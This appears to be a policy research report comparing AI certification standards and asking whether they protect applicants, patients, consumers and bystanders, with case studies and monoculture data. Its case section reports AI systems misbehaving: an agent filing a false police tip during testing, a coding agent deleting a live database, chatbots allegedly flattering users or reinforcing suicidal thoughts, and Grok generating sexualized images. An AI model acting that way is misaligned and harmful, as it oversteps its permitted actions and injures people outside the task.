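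One security requirement, B003, may work against outsiders. It limits public disclosure of technical details such as model architecture, training data and performance metrics. Those details can help attackers, but they can also help journalists, researchers and applicants' lawyers, and a vendor could cite B003 as a reason for not publishing error rates. E017, under which a vendor documents the system's characteristics and behavior, could offset this, but it is optional, and so is its control on defining how to share the documents with outsiders (a "may" control).

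### What a rejected applicant could ask for

Someone the screening agent wrongly rejected would want to know that an AI system had judged her, learn why it rejected her, have a person review the decision, and recover what she lost.

E016 comes nearest to notice. It obliges the vendor to tell users when they are dealing with AI, and its controls include disclosure when an agent makes decisions without human oversight. An applicant who books her interview through the agent's chat window is a user and would learn that much. If the agent reads her CV inside the employer's recruitment software, the user is presumably the recruiter, and she may never hear of the agent. (E016 also asks for machine-readable labels on AI-generated media, which can help members of the public who have never dealt with the vendor.)

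E015 requires logs of what the agent did, partly so that people can explain its behavior later. The vendor doesn't have to show the logs to the applicant, but they could still help her a good deal if she sues, because a court may order the company to produce them. Without logs, there might be nothing to produce. To that extent, certification makes a lawsuit easier to win and raises the pass-through share, the part of her loss that the employer ends up bearing.

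The standard does not require vendors to offer an appeal to a person harmed by their AI. C007, on flagging risky outputs for human review, is optional, and even a vendor that adopts it can leave out the reviewers, because the procedures for them are a "may" control. C009, also optional, covers ways for users to stop the agent or report a problem. No requirement provides for compensation. The steps listed under the failure plans include freezing the system, notifying customers and adjusting the model, with advice on insurance claims as an extra.

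AIUC gives a better list in its own letter, where it recommends that financial firms collect evidence on important or risky systems, including "contestability and redress testing" where relevant. This means testing whether people can challenge a decision and whether the firm corrects its mistakes. AIUC-1 requires neither test. The two documents are consistent if, as AIUC argues in the letter, the firm that uses an agent must check matters that depend on its own setting. For example, a vendor can't test an appeals desk that only the employer can staff. But then an employer with a certificate still has all of that work to do, and the certificate gives it no incentive to start.

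AIUC also told the Board that certificates should inform the judgment of firms and their supervisors but never replace it, and that a provider's certificate does not show that a customer has set up the system properly. The second point is more than a routine disclaimer, because AIUC included it in wording it proposed for the Board's report. The company warned that relying on a few assessors or test methods can produce "correlated false confidence", and it disclosed its commercial interest in outside assurance.

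Even so, the letter has the same main focus as the standard. AIUC proposes sorting AI incidents by consequence, with categories for customer harm, financial loss, data exposure, service disruption, regulatory breach, market impact and avoided harm. A lost job offer would probably fit one of these categories only if the rejection had broken a rule.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the duty to assess impacts

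Among the standards written for buyers, ISO/IEC 42001 most clearly requires companies to consider outsiders. To be certified, a company must assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, record the results, take them into account when it assesses risk, and repeat the assessment at planned intervals or before significant changes. These duties are in the main clauses, which no certified company may drop. A companion document, ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), gives guidance on when to do an assessment, whom to consider and what to record, but companies can't be certified against it.

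If the screening vendor followed both documents, its staff would list job applicants among the people affected, ask how the agent treats gaps in employment, and consider what happens if a busy employer relies on the score without reading the application. They would be looking for a harm that AIUC-1 does not require them to list.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor decides which of its systems the certificate covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A vendor of hiring software, for example, might write that applicants with employment gaps receive lower scores, rate the harm as moderate, and accept it because employers make the final decision. An auditor can object if the vendor skipped the assessment or ignored its own criteria, but has little basis for refusing a certificate if the record is complete and the criteria are merely lenient.

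The vendor also controls who reads the assessment. It must keep the document and can share it, where appropriate, with interested parties it identifies. The certifier sees it during the audit. A buyer normally sees the certificate and its scope, and might obtain more by asking. Rejected applicants could at most learn that the certificate exists.

An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists a control that AIUC-1 lacks, a way for interested parties to report adverse impacts. ISO's definition of an interested party includes anyone affected by the organization's decisions, so an applicant who suspected the agent had harmed them could have somewhere to complain. However, the company may leave out the control if it gives a justification, and the control doesn't oblige it to change a decision.

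Buyers' demand alone doesn't explain why ISO/IEC 42001 mentions outsiders. Part of the reason is presumably who wrote it. ISO and IEC bring together experts from around the world, according to CEPA. National standards bodies send the delegates, who can come from government and universities as well as companies. Buyers adopted the standard without choosing its contents. Cost is probably another reason. An assessment takes some staff time but costs far less than retraining the agent or hiring people to reread applications, so even a buyer with a small pass-through share may not mind paying for it.

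A written assessment can still change what a company does. An engineer who has to describe a harm may decide to fix it, and a plaintiff could use the assessment as evidence that the vendor knew about the harm. The prospect of a lawsuit could also encourage vague assessments, so the net effect is unclear.

Sigman describes ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 as complementary. Combining them could help applicants more than the two certificates would separately. A vendor could take the harms from its ISO/IEC 42001 impact assessment, add them to the risk list that AIUC-1 requires under C001, and have outside experts test for them every quarter under C012. Neither standard requires a vendor to do this, but a buyer could ask for it in one line of a contract, and a regulator could ask for it too.

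### SOC 2 and the privacy category

In a SOC 2 examination, accountants judge whether a service company's controls meet the company's own objectives, including its commitments to customers. For the processing integrity category, they assess whether the system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized. A hiring agent that marks down every applicant with an employment gap, as its designers intended, could satisfy all of these criteria.

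Although the report is written for corporate customers, its privacy category also covers outsiders whose personal information a company holds. The criteria include giving them notice and access to their information, correcting errors and resolving complaints. If the vendor recorded an applicant's dates of employment wrongly, she could ask it to correct them, which might remove the employment gap that cost her the interview. She would have no similar way to challenge a conclusion the agent drew from correct dates.

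The privacy category is optional, though. Accountants also restrict a SOC 2 report to readers who know the system well enough to interpret it. These are mainly customers and prospective customers, who typically receive it in confidence. An applicant would have trouble finding out whether the vendor's report included privacy.

The AICPA's proposed revision would add AI to the SOC 2 criteria. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), the October draft covers model monitoring, prompt manipulation, the poisoning of training data, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decision-making. If the AICPA approves the draft, it will apply to examinations that start on or after December 31, 2027, and companies may adopt it earlier. The additions are "points of focus", which under the existing criteria help an accountant apply a criterion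 but are not requirements. The final wording, and how accountants read it, will determine whether "risks" include risks to the people the software makes decisions about.

Anyone may comment on the draft, including groups that represent job applicants or tenants. But these groups rarely read accounting consultations, and accounting firms and software companies can more easily spare the time and expertise to respond.

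### Harm by harm

The table compares the three standards on harms that the home-care company's agent, or another one like it, could cause.

| Harm | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of personal data | Safeguards and a breach plan | Company assesses the risk and chooses controls | Accountant examines security controls |
| Planted instruction hijacks the agent | Outside tests at least quarterly | Company assesses the risk and chooses controls | General security controls; draft adds prompt manipulation |
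| Invented fact misleads a consumer | Safeguards and quarterly outside tests | Company assesses the impact | Partly, if the report covers processing integrity |
| Biased rejection | Quarterly tests include bias; checks for patterns are extra | Company assesses the impact and sets the limit | Little now; draft adds automated decisions |
| No explanation or appeal | Logs, which applicants have no right to see | Channel for reporting impacts, unless justifiably excluded | Complaints and corrections about personal data, if the report covers privacy |
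| Copying of protected work | Record of the model provider's protections | Company assesses the impact | Little |
| Help with an attack on the public | Model developer's test results | Company assesses the impact on society | Little |
| Same quirk in many employers' agents | No requirement | Possible subject of a society-wide assessment | No requirement |

AIUC-1 requires tests of the agent or specific safeguards for the top three rows, where the buyer or its paying clients suffer early. For the lower rows, it mostly requires companies to assess or document. This is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic in the last section. ISO/IEC 42001 departs from this pattern much more in what companies must consider than in what they must do.

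Requirements show only what a vendor may omit and still keep its certificate. Many vendors will adopt "may" controls because their customers ask for them or because their engineers care. The hundreds of technical tests that AIUC runs on an agent might include paired CVs, and auditors might demand more or less evidence than the wording suggests. The wording also changes with the quarterly revisions. AIUC merged two requirements into others in early 2026, so a vendor certified today may face different rules from those of July.

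Coverage also doesn't measure how often a harm happens. Foundation-model developers may handle weapons risks well enough that F002's thin control doesn't harm the public. A harm with three separate requirements, such as invented facts, may remain common because nobody knows how to prevent it reliably.

### The reply that law covers the rest

Defenders of private certification can answer that no standard covers everything or should try to. A car inspection is worth having even though it doesn't assess the driver. AIUC-1 is useful because testers can check specific things repeatedly. A version that also covered fair hiring, labor-market effects and compensation would cost small vendors more and might leave auditors unsure what to check. Public law exists to protect people who can't bargain, and people could object that nobody elected a private company to decide what applicants deserve.

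AIUC says its own product does not replace a financial firm's legal obligations. Under E012, a vendor must identify the AI laws that apply to it, document how it will comply, and review the list every six months. If a legislature gave applicants a right to reasons, certified vendors would have to add that law to their lists. The standard can therefore alert companies to laws they might otherwise overlook, although the auditor checks only the documentation.

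This division of labor is sound where the law is in force and the buyer understands what its certificate covers. The sellers of certificates don't make that coverage easy to understand. BSI says that AIUC certification helps a company show that its agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced its registry entry for AIUC-1 as a way for enterprises to identify providers with safe agents. Both statements are addressed to enterprises and are fair when read that way, but an employer's board might take "safe" to include safe for applicants and cancel a bias test it would otherwise have commissioned.

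Leaving the rest to law also works better for some victims than for others. A novelist whose book an agent reproduces can compare the two texts and call a lawyer, so she needs little from AIUC-1. A rejected applicant can't compare her score with anyone else's. Before she or a regulator can use whatever rights the law gives her, somebody has to compare how the agent treats different groups, and the vendor can do that most cheaply, once for all its customers. The European standard for high-risk AI published in July 2026 shows that a standard can start from legal duties. CEPA contrasts its focus on specific obligations under the AI Act with ISO/IEC 42001's concern for management in general. If rejected applicants are left to rely on the law, a legislature or regulator must order the comparison, because buyers haven't asked for it.

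## Recorded AI harms to consumers, applicants and bystanders

Court files and news reports describe people whom AI systems hurt or allegedly hurt. These records help test the argument that buyers pay mainly to prevent their own losses, because they usually show who lost what and whether the company that bought the system had a stake in preventing the loss. Most of the lawsuits are undecided, so many of the details are one side's allegations.

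### Job applicants, tenants and patients

Derek Mobley began applying in 2018 to employers that use Workday's recruitment software. He applied for 80 to 100 positions and got none, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). Mobley is Black, is over 40 and has anxiety and depression. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission dismissed his discrimination complaint in November 2022, and three months later he sued Workday rather than the employers.

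In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, a group suit that people must choose to join. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined. The judge has also kept claims under California law because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

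On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the collective and to refuse class certification, which would let a few plaintiffs sue for everyone in their position. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings, in which Workday says that employers made all the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 applicants. The court has not ruled. If Workday is right, many of these people may have no claim. But applicants can't see whether an employer switched on a scoring feature, so a rejected person can find out little without a lawsuit.

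Workday announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in 2025, years after Mobley's first applications, so his case can't show whether the impact assessment behind the certificate works. AIUC-1's optional fairness checks could compare how such software ranks older and younger applicants, but the employers had little reason to ask for these checks because none of them is a defendant.

The tenant-screening company SafeRent faced a similar suit and settled it. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment in 2021 with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of the rent. The property manager rejected her because of her SafeRent score. She sent references showing 16 years of on-time payments, but the manager replied that it didn't accept appeals and couldn't override the result. She ended up renting a more expensive apartment. She argued in her lawsuit that the score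 relied on credit history and did not account for her voucher, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay about $2.3 million in a settlement that a federal judge approved in November 2024. For five years, the company may not give voucher holders such a score unless an outside organization acceptable to the plaintiffs has validated it. This requirement is close to a certificate designed for the people being scored, and the plaintiffs obtained it only by suing. The landlord had some interest in a better score, because a voucher guarantees part of the rent and Louis had a good record. But it could rent the apartment to the next applicant and never learn whether Louis would have been a good tenant.

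In the third case, the company using the AI system may have profited from the harm. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, his private Medicare insurer, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, attributes the cutoff to nH Predict in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. This algorithm compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. The case became public in November 2023, when Lokken's estate sued and the news site STAT reported on the algorithm. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides care planning and doesn't decide coverage.

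Potter also describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. An audit of nH Predict could have measured how well it predicts recovery, but it would probably not have covered the managers' target. That target could lead to bad decisions for unusual patients even if the predictions were accurate on average.

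In the earlier arithmetic, a harm always cost the buyer something. Here a wrongful cutoff saves the insurer money unless the patient successfully appeals. Suppose an insurer wrongly ends ten days of care at a hypothetical $500 a day. The complaint alleges that about 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, the insurer would give back an average of $9 of the $5,000 it saved. Better predictions would cost such an insurer money, so apart from the risk of lawsuits and regulation, it would have no financial reason to ask for a certificate that required them. UnitedHealth had also bought naviHealth, the company that made the tool, so the buyer was not independent of the maker.

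The lawsuit has advanced slowly. The judge held that federal Medicare law overrides several of the state-law claims but let the contract claims proceed, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the patients could sue over a broken promise because the plan's materials had promised that clinicians would make coverage decisions. Mobley has no contract with Workday, so he has no such promise to sue over.

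By August 2026 the patients and UnitedHealth were arguing about damages. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) proposes measuring the loss partly by how much members overpaid for their plans. UnitedHealth wanted to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which limits suits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. Almost three years after the complaint, expert reports and class certification were still to come.

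### Consumers of chatbots

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt to buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812, including interest and fees.

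This case counts against the claim that buyers' certificates don't protect outsiders. Any airline would want its chatbot to describe fares correctly, because wrong answers lose it money and, in this case, brought it worldwide ridicule. If one of AIUC-1's quarterly tests for invented facts had compared the chatbot's answers with the airline's published policy, it would probably have found the error, which would have protected the customer even if the customer didn't know the certificate existed.

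Teenagers used Character.AI directly, not through an airline or other business. The app lets people talk with chatbots that play characters, including some that present themselves as therapists. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Several states then began investigations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families.

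Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, points to both the lawsuits and weak revenue. Anyone who still has a claim now joins the other creditors, as in Shavell's analysis of firms with too few assets. The company had voluntarily limited what minors could do in the app, but the states warned that a new owner could lift these limits.

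The bankruptcy also put users' privacy at risk, because the company planned to auction its platform and users' private chats on December 1. The records cover more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered by minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale. Bidders are unlikely to ask for stronger privacy, because the chats are part of what they would be buying.

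Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor, romanticized death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he described suicidal thoughts. The suit is one of 33 before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The central legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to stricter liability, or a service, as the company argues.

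State governments are also suing OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes coordinated complaints that eight attorneys general filed in October, after Florida sued in June. The states accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims and collecting children's data without proper consent. They also object to the age rating of 12 or 13 and over that OpenAI claimed for its app. Such a rating is the closest thing to a certificate for a parent choosing an app, and the states say parents could not rely on it.

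A bank that put a chatbot on its website would want evidence that it handles suicidal customers safely, and AIUC-1's tests for harmful outputs could supply some. A parent has no way to ask for those tests. Families may still benefit indirectly, because a developer that makes its model safer for business customers can use the same model in its consumer app. This helps less with features that only consumer products need, such as those that encourage users to become attached to a chatbot. The states allege in their complaints that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to keep people talking.

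Nor does OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate have to cover its consumer app, since the company chooses the scope.

### Bystanders

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in ordinary photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of them sexualized women.

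The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 of them (about 65%) as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up, that makes about 3 million images, including some 23,000 of children, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports. The sampling error on the total is only about 30,000 images. The definition of "sexualized" matters far more, and so does consent. CCDH did not assess consent, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so some of the adults pictured may have agreed to the images or made them of themselves.

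X restricted the feature on January 14, though Engadget noted reports that the separate Grok app still undressed real people in images. Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament who had campaigned against such images, sued xAI in June over pictures of herself. She wants the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports. In late October, Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) still described the case as a test of how British privacy law applies to AI. The communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), published an update on its own Grok investigation the same month. In a separate case that puts responsibility on the user instead of the company, xAI has sued a user in South Carolina for allegedly making sexual images of children with Grok, according to *xAI’s first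 lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A company that licensed Grok for office work would have wanted to prevent it from undressing colleagues in photographs, and content filters are among the first controls in AIUC-1. But X and xAI belong to the same corporate group, so X had no outside vendor to ask for a certificate. The women in the photographs might never have used either service.

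Voice cloning also hurts people who never chose the software. In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell of Florida handed over $15,000 in cash after a caller who sounded like her crying daughter said she had caused a car accident. The family believes that criminals had cloned the daughter's voice, although it is seldom possible to tell from a phone call alone whether software produced a voice, or which software did. Businesses can be victims too. In early 2024 an employee at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of senior colleagues.

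Arup could demand certificates from every vendor it uses, but it had no dealings with whoever supplied the criminals' tools. Voice-cloning companies sell to publishers and advertisers, who mainly want realistic voices, and may also sell to the criminals. Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four relied on little more than the user's statement that they had the right to clone the voice. Checking that the speaker consents would protect the Brightwells, but it makes the product slower to use. Some corporate customers might want the check anyway, for example to keep strangers from copying their chief executive's voice.

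The last case happened before any sale. In July 2026, during testing at Anthropic, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so the known damage was small. Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

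A business would want to know if an agent might send false reports to the police in its name, and AIUC-1 requires limits on what an agent can do with other software. But auditors assess the product on sale, and the agent in this case sent its false reports during the developer's own tests. Certification also involves a lot of testing, so more certification could expose bystanders to more of these accidents if testers connect agents to real websites instead of copies.

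### Which harms a careful buyer would have prevented

| Case | Who bore the loss | Would a careful buyer have wanted to prevent it? | What AIUC-1 would have tested or required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | Rejected applicants (alleged) | Weakly, since only the vendor is a defendant | Biased outputs; comparing groups is optional |
| SafeRent | Tenants with vouchers | Partly, since it lost a reliable tenant | Biased outputs; comparing groups is optional |
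| nH Predict | Patients and families (alleged) | No, since early cutoffs saved money | Possibly accuracy, but no limit on staff targets |
| Air Canada | A customer | Yes | Invented facts |
| Character.AI and OpenAI | Users and families (alleged) | There was no business buyer | Harmful outputs, if the vendor had sought a certificate |
| Grok images | People in the photographs | Yes for an office product, but X was in the same group | Harmful outputs, if the vendor had sought a certificate |
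| Voice cloning | Families, and firms such as Arup | Seldom, since the user may be the criminal | Little |
| False murder tip | Police | Yes, once the agent was on sale | Limits on tools, but only in the finished product |

The buyer's interest most clearly matches the outsider's in the Air Canada and false tip cases. The same would be true of the Grok images if they had come from a product that businesses buy. Counting the Grok images, that makes three of the eight cases, which is enough to show that buyers' demands can protect other people.

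Buyers asking for too little can explain only some of these harms. Character.AI, ChatGPT and Grok had no buyer who could have asked for more, and UnitedHealth owned its vendor. A stricter AIUC-1 would not have helped these victims unless a law or a court had required the companies to meet it. It could have helped Mobley and Louis, because independent employers and landlords were choosing a vendor.

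### What the incident databases count

Three public databases collect such cases. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports from the public and has editors review them. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Stanford University's annual AI Index used it to count 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%.

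The OECD runs a monitor that automatically searches news articles and groups those about the same event. It classes an event as an incident if it caused harm, such as injury, a violation of rights or damage to property, and as a hazard if it only could have. Anthropic's false tip might therefore count as an incident in the first database and as a hazard in the OECD's. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by type of risk and severity, so agreement between those two sources' figures isn't independent confirmation.

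None of the three sources records whether the victim had a contract with the vendor or the buyer, so they can't be used to calculate the share of harms that fall on outsiders. The OECD's monitor comes closest by tagging the groups affected, such as consumers, workers, children and the general public. But one event can have several tags, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. The tags also don't show whether a victim was an outsider, since a child might be a user of Character.AI or a stranger in a photograph that someone gave to Grok.

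Even with the right labels, the share of harm that fell on each group would depend on the unit of counting. All three databases group reports by event. If Air Canada's wrong answer and Grok's images each count as one event, half of the harm fell on a consumer and half on bystanders. If each wrong answer or image counts separately, practically all of it fell on bystanders, because Moffatt received one message and Grok produced at least 1.8 million images. Anyone who quotes a share from these databases should say which unit it uses.

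Uneven reporting also distorts the totals. The Grok images were public, so journalists could count them. Most people whom a screening tool rejects receive a rejection email and have nothing to report, so the databases probably contain far too few decision subjects. The harms that buyers have least reason to prevent are therefore also the hardest to find in the record.

Incident databases also miss losses to buyers themselves, because a company whose agent leaks files or breaks a system may prefer to settle quietly with its vendor. The public learned in July 2025 that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database only because the customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, complained about it online. Most corporate customers would call a lawyer first. If certificates prevent many such failures, the databases would hardly show it. The press also prefers strange or tragic stories, and its growing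 interest in AI could account for some of the rise in recorded incidents between 2024 and 2025.

### Rates and causes

A case report covers the people known to have been harmed but usually omits how many people the system handled, which makes a rate of harm hard to estimate. For example, the 90% error rate attributed to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit and is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the error rate for all denials may be much lower.

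Private Medicare insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, with or without AI, according to national figures that Potter cites. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. If every reversed denial was wrong and every failed appeal involved a correct one, then between about 10% and 98% of all the denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were. Narrowing that range would require independent doctors to review a random sample of all the denials.

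Establishing what caused a harm is harder still. In the Workday case, the company says that applicants' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. But people joined the case because employers had turned them down, so their statements would report rejections whether or not the software made a difference. A useful comparison would include the applicants who were hired and their ages, but Workday says the data in the case doesn't contain those ages.

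Causation is also hard to establish in the lawsuits over suicides. Chat logs can show what ChatGPT wrote to Mathias Habib, but not what he would have done without it. A court may still find that OpenAI should have designed the chatbot differently. And 33 lawsuits can't establish whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk of suicide among its hundreds of millions of users, some of whom it may have persuaded to seek help. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and didn't use it.

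Air Canada's chatbot might have passed every certification test and still given Moffatt a wrong answer, since testers try only some of the questions that customers ask. To learn whether certification reduces harm, researchers would need to know how often certified and uncertified systems fail at comparable work. The incident databases can't supply these rates, because they don't record how many decisions each system made or whether its vendor held a certificate.

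## Harms that appear only across many buyers

Even if researchers had reliable failure rates for every certified system, they would miss harms that depend on how the failures overlap. For example, if each employer's hiring software has a 20% error rate, a job applicant is hurt more when the next employer's software makes the same mistake as the last.

### Ten employers with the same error rate

Suppose a qualified carer applies to ten home-care companies, and each company's screening agent wrongly rejects 20% of good candidates. If the agents err independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the companies all rent the same agent and it gives her the same result each time, the chance is one in five.

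An auditor would find a 20% error rate at each company in both cases, and couldn't distinguish the cases by comparing the ten audit reports. Someone would have to follow the same applicants across employers.

Most markets probably fall in between. The middle row of the table shows a hypothetical market in which one good candidate in twenty has something on her CV, such as a foreign qualification, that every agent misreads, and the agents' other errors are independent. A correlation of 0 means that two agents' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always misjudge the same people.

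| How the agents' errors overlap | Error rate in each audit | Correlation between two agents' errors | Chance that all ten reject a good candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 0 | 1 in 10 million |
| One candidate in twenty confuses every agent | 20% | 0.21 | 1 in 20 |
| Same agent, same errors | 20% | 1 | 1 in 5 |

In every row, good candidates average two wrongful rejections in ten applications. In the top row, almost all of them get several interviews. In the bottom row, four in five get ten interviews and the rest get none.

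In every row, an employer loses a good candidate a fifth of the time, so it has no reason to pay for a move from the bottom row to the top. Its pass-through share may even shrink, because if the carer sues, the employer can argue that the nine other rejections would have left her out of work anyway.

Researchers call the reliance of many decision-makers on the same algorithm algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire one candidate each, one after the other, using either their own judgment or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own judgment. Two separate judgments contain more information than one, and the second firm may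 spot a candidate the first overlooked. A certificate that steers every employer to the same good product could therefore make hiring worse overall, unless the product is so accurate that a second opinion adds little.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring the overlap by dividing the observed rate at which people fail everywhere by the rate expected if each system erred independently. This ratio is 1 in the top row of the table and about two million in the bottom row.

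### Four million real applications

A rejected applicant such as Derek Mobley sees only his own results, and an employer sees only its own applicants, so the best evidence has to come from a vendor. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained models to recognize people who play like the employer's current staff in a given role, and some positions shared a model. It recommended against 41.8% of applications. The paper treats these as rejections because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for people to read.

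Among applicants to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with about 3% if each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate. Among applicants to ten positions, 4% got none, also well above the rate expected from independent rejections. The researchers then ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant was acceptable to at least 52 of them. But under realistic patterns of job seeking, an applicant needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

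This doesn't show that the software wrongly rejected anyone. The researchers had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, and a weak applicant will fail in many places even if every employer judges independently and well. They compare their result with an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejection everywhere was no more common in that experiment than chance predicts. But the economists had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had much less reason to agree. Games may also differ from software that reads CVs.

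The study also shows that an audit can be too broad. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a gap that American regulators would not normally investigate. But when positions were examined separately, about 11% fell below the regulators' threshold for Black applicants, and these positions drew about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. An auditor would therefore have to examine each job separately to find these gaps, and also compare results across jobs to find the people rejected everywhere.

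Certification could help with both. pymetrics gave each applicant a single identity number across employers, so it could have counted the people whom all its customers' models rejected. A standard could require every hiring vendor to report that count to an outside tester, although employers gain nothing by asking for it. A harder problem is that this harm depends on the market, while a certificate describes a single product or company. An agent that is harmless with three customers can become harmful with three hundred, without any change to its code. Nor can any vendor count the applicants whom its competitors also reject. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want regulators to use their investigative powers to get vendors' data, and legislators to consider giving researchers a right of access. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily.

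### Different vendors, similar mistakes

Employers can avoid relying on a shared tool by buying from different vendors, but this helps only if the vendors' products make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents. When two models in a set of 71 both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Wrong answers overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

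The team also simulated hiring with real CVs. Twenty employers each interviewed the quarter of applicants their software ranked highest. If the rankings were random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates, but buying from different companies had clearly not given applicants twenty independent chances.

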